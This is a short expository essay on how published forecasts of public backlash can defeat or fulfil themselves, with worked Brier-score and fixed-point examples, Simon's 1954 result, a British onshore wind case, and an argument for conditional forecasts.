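A forecast can help prevent the backlash it predicts. If a developer reads that a project has a 60% chance of cancellation, moves it two miles from the nearest house and meets no opposition, the forecast was useful but still gets a poor Brier score of 0.36.

A forecast of backlash can also be self-fulfilling. Officials who expect anger may apologise for a rule before anyone has complained, and opponents who read that they have a good chance of winning may find it easier to raise money. The most worrying case is a popular policy that officials drop because they fear a minority. In 2015 the British government gave local objectors something close to a veto over new onshore wind turbines in England, although around two-thirds of people supported onshore wind in the government's own surveys. Applications almost stopped. A new government removed the restriction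 in 2024.

A defender of forecasting can reply that people's reactions are predictable too. Suppose that officials soften a rule more when the published forecast is higher:

Actual chance of backlash = 0.6 − 0.5 × published forecast

If the actual chance is 30% when the forecaster publishes 60%, but 40% when the forecaster publishes 40%, then the 40% forecast is still right after people react to it. Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that such a forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the published number.

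Now suppose that the forecast mainly encourages opponents:

Actual chance of backlash = 0.1 + 0.6 × published forecast

The self-consistent forecast, the one that would still be accurate after publication, is 25%. Publishing 60% would raise the actual chance to 46%, so a forecaster who exaggerated the risk would look partly right because the forecast itself had caused trouble. The weakness of this reply is that nobody knows the real equation for a given town, or even whether publication raises or lowers the chance.

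Conditional forecasts avoid much of the difficulty. The forecaster could give a 60% chance of cancellation if the developer keeps the original site and 25% if it moves the project. If the developer moves the project, only the second forecast is scored, and its Brier score is 0.06 if the project survives. Keeping forecasts private until the decision would prevent opponents from reacting to them, but a public authority that did so would sacrifice the openness that makes its use of forecasts legitimate.

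A conditional forecast of backlash can be checked only if the policy goes ahead. If officials drop every rule with a forecast chance of backlash above 30%, they will never find out whether those forecasts were too high. They can test some of the forecasts by trying a few of the more popular rules they would otherwise drop, in a single county or for a limited period, and recording what happens.
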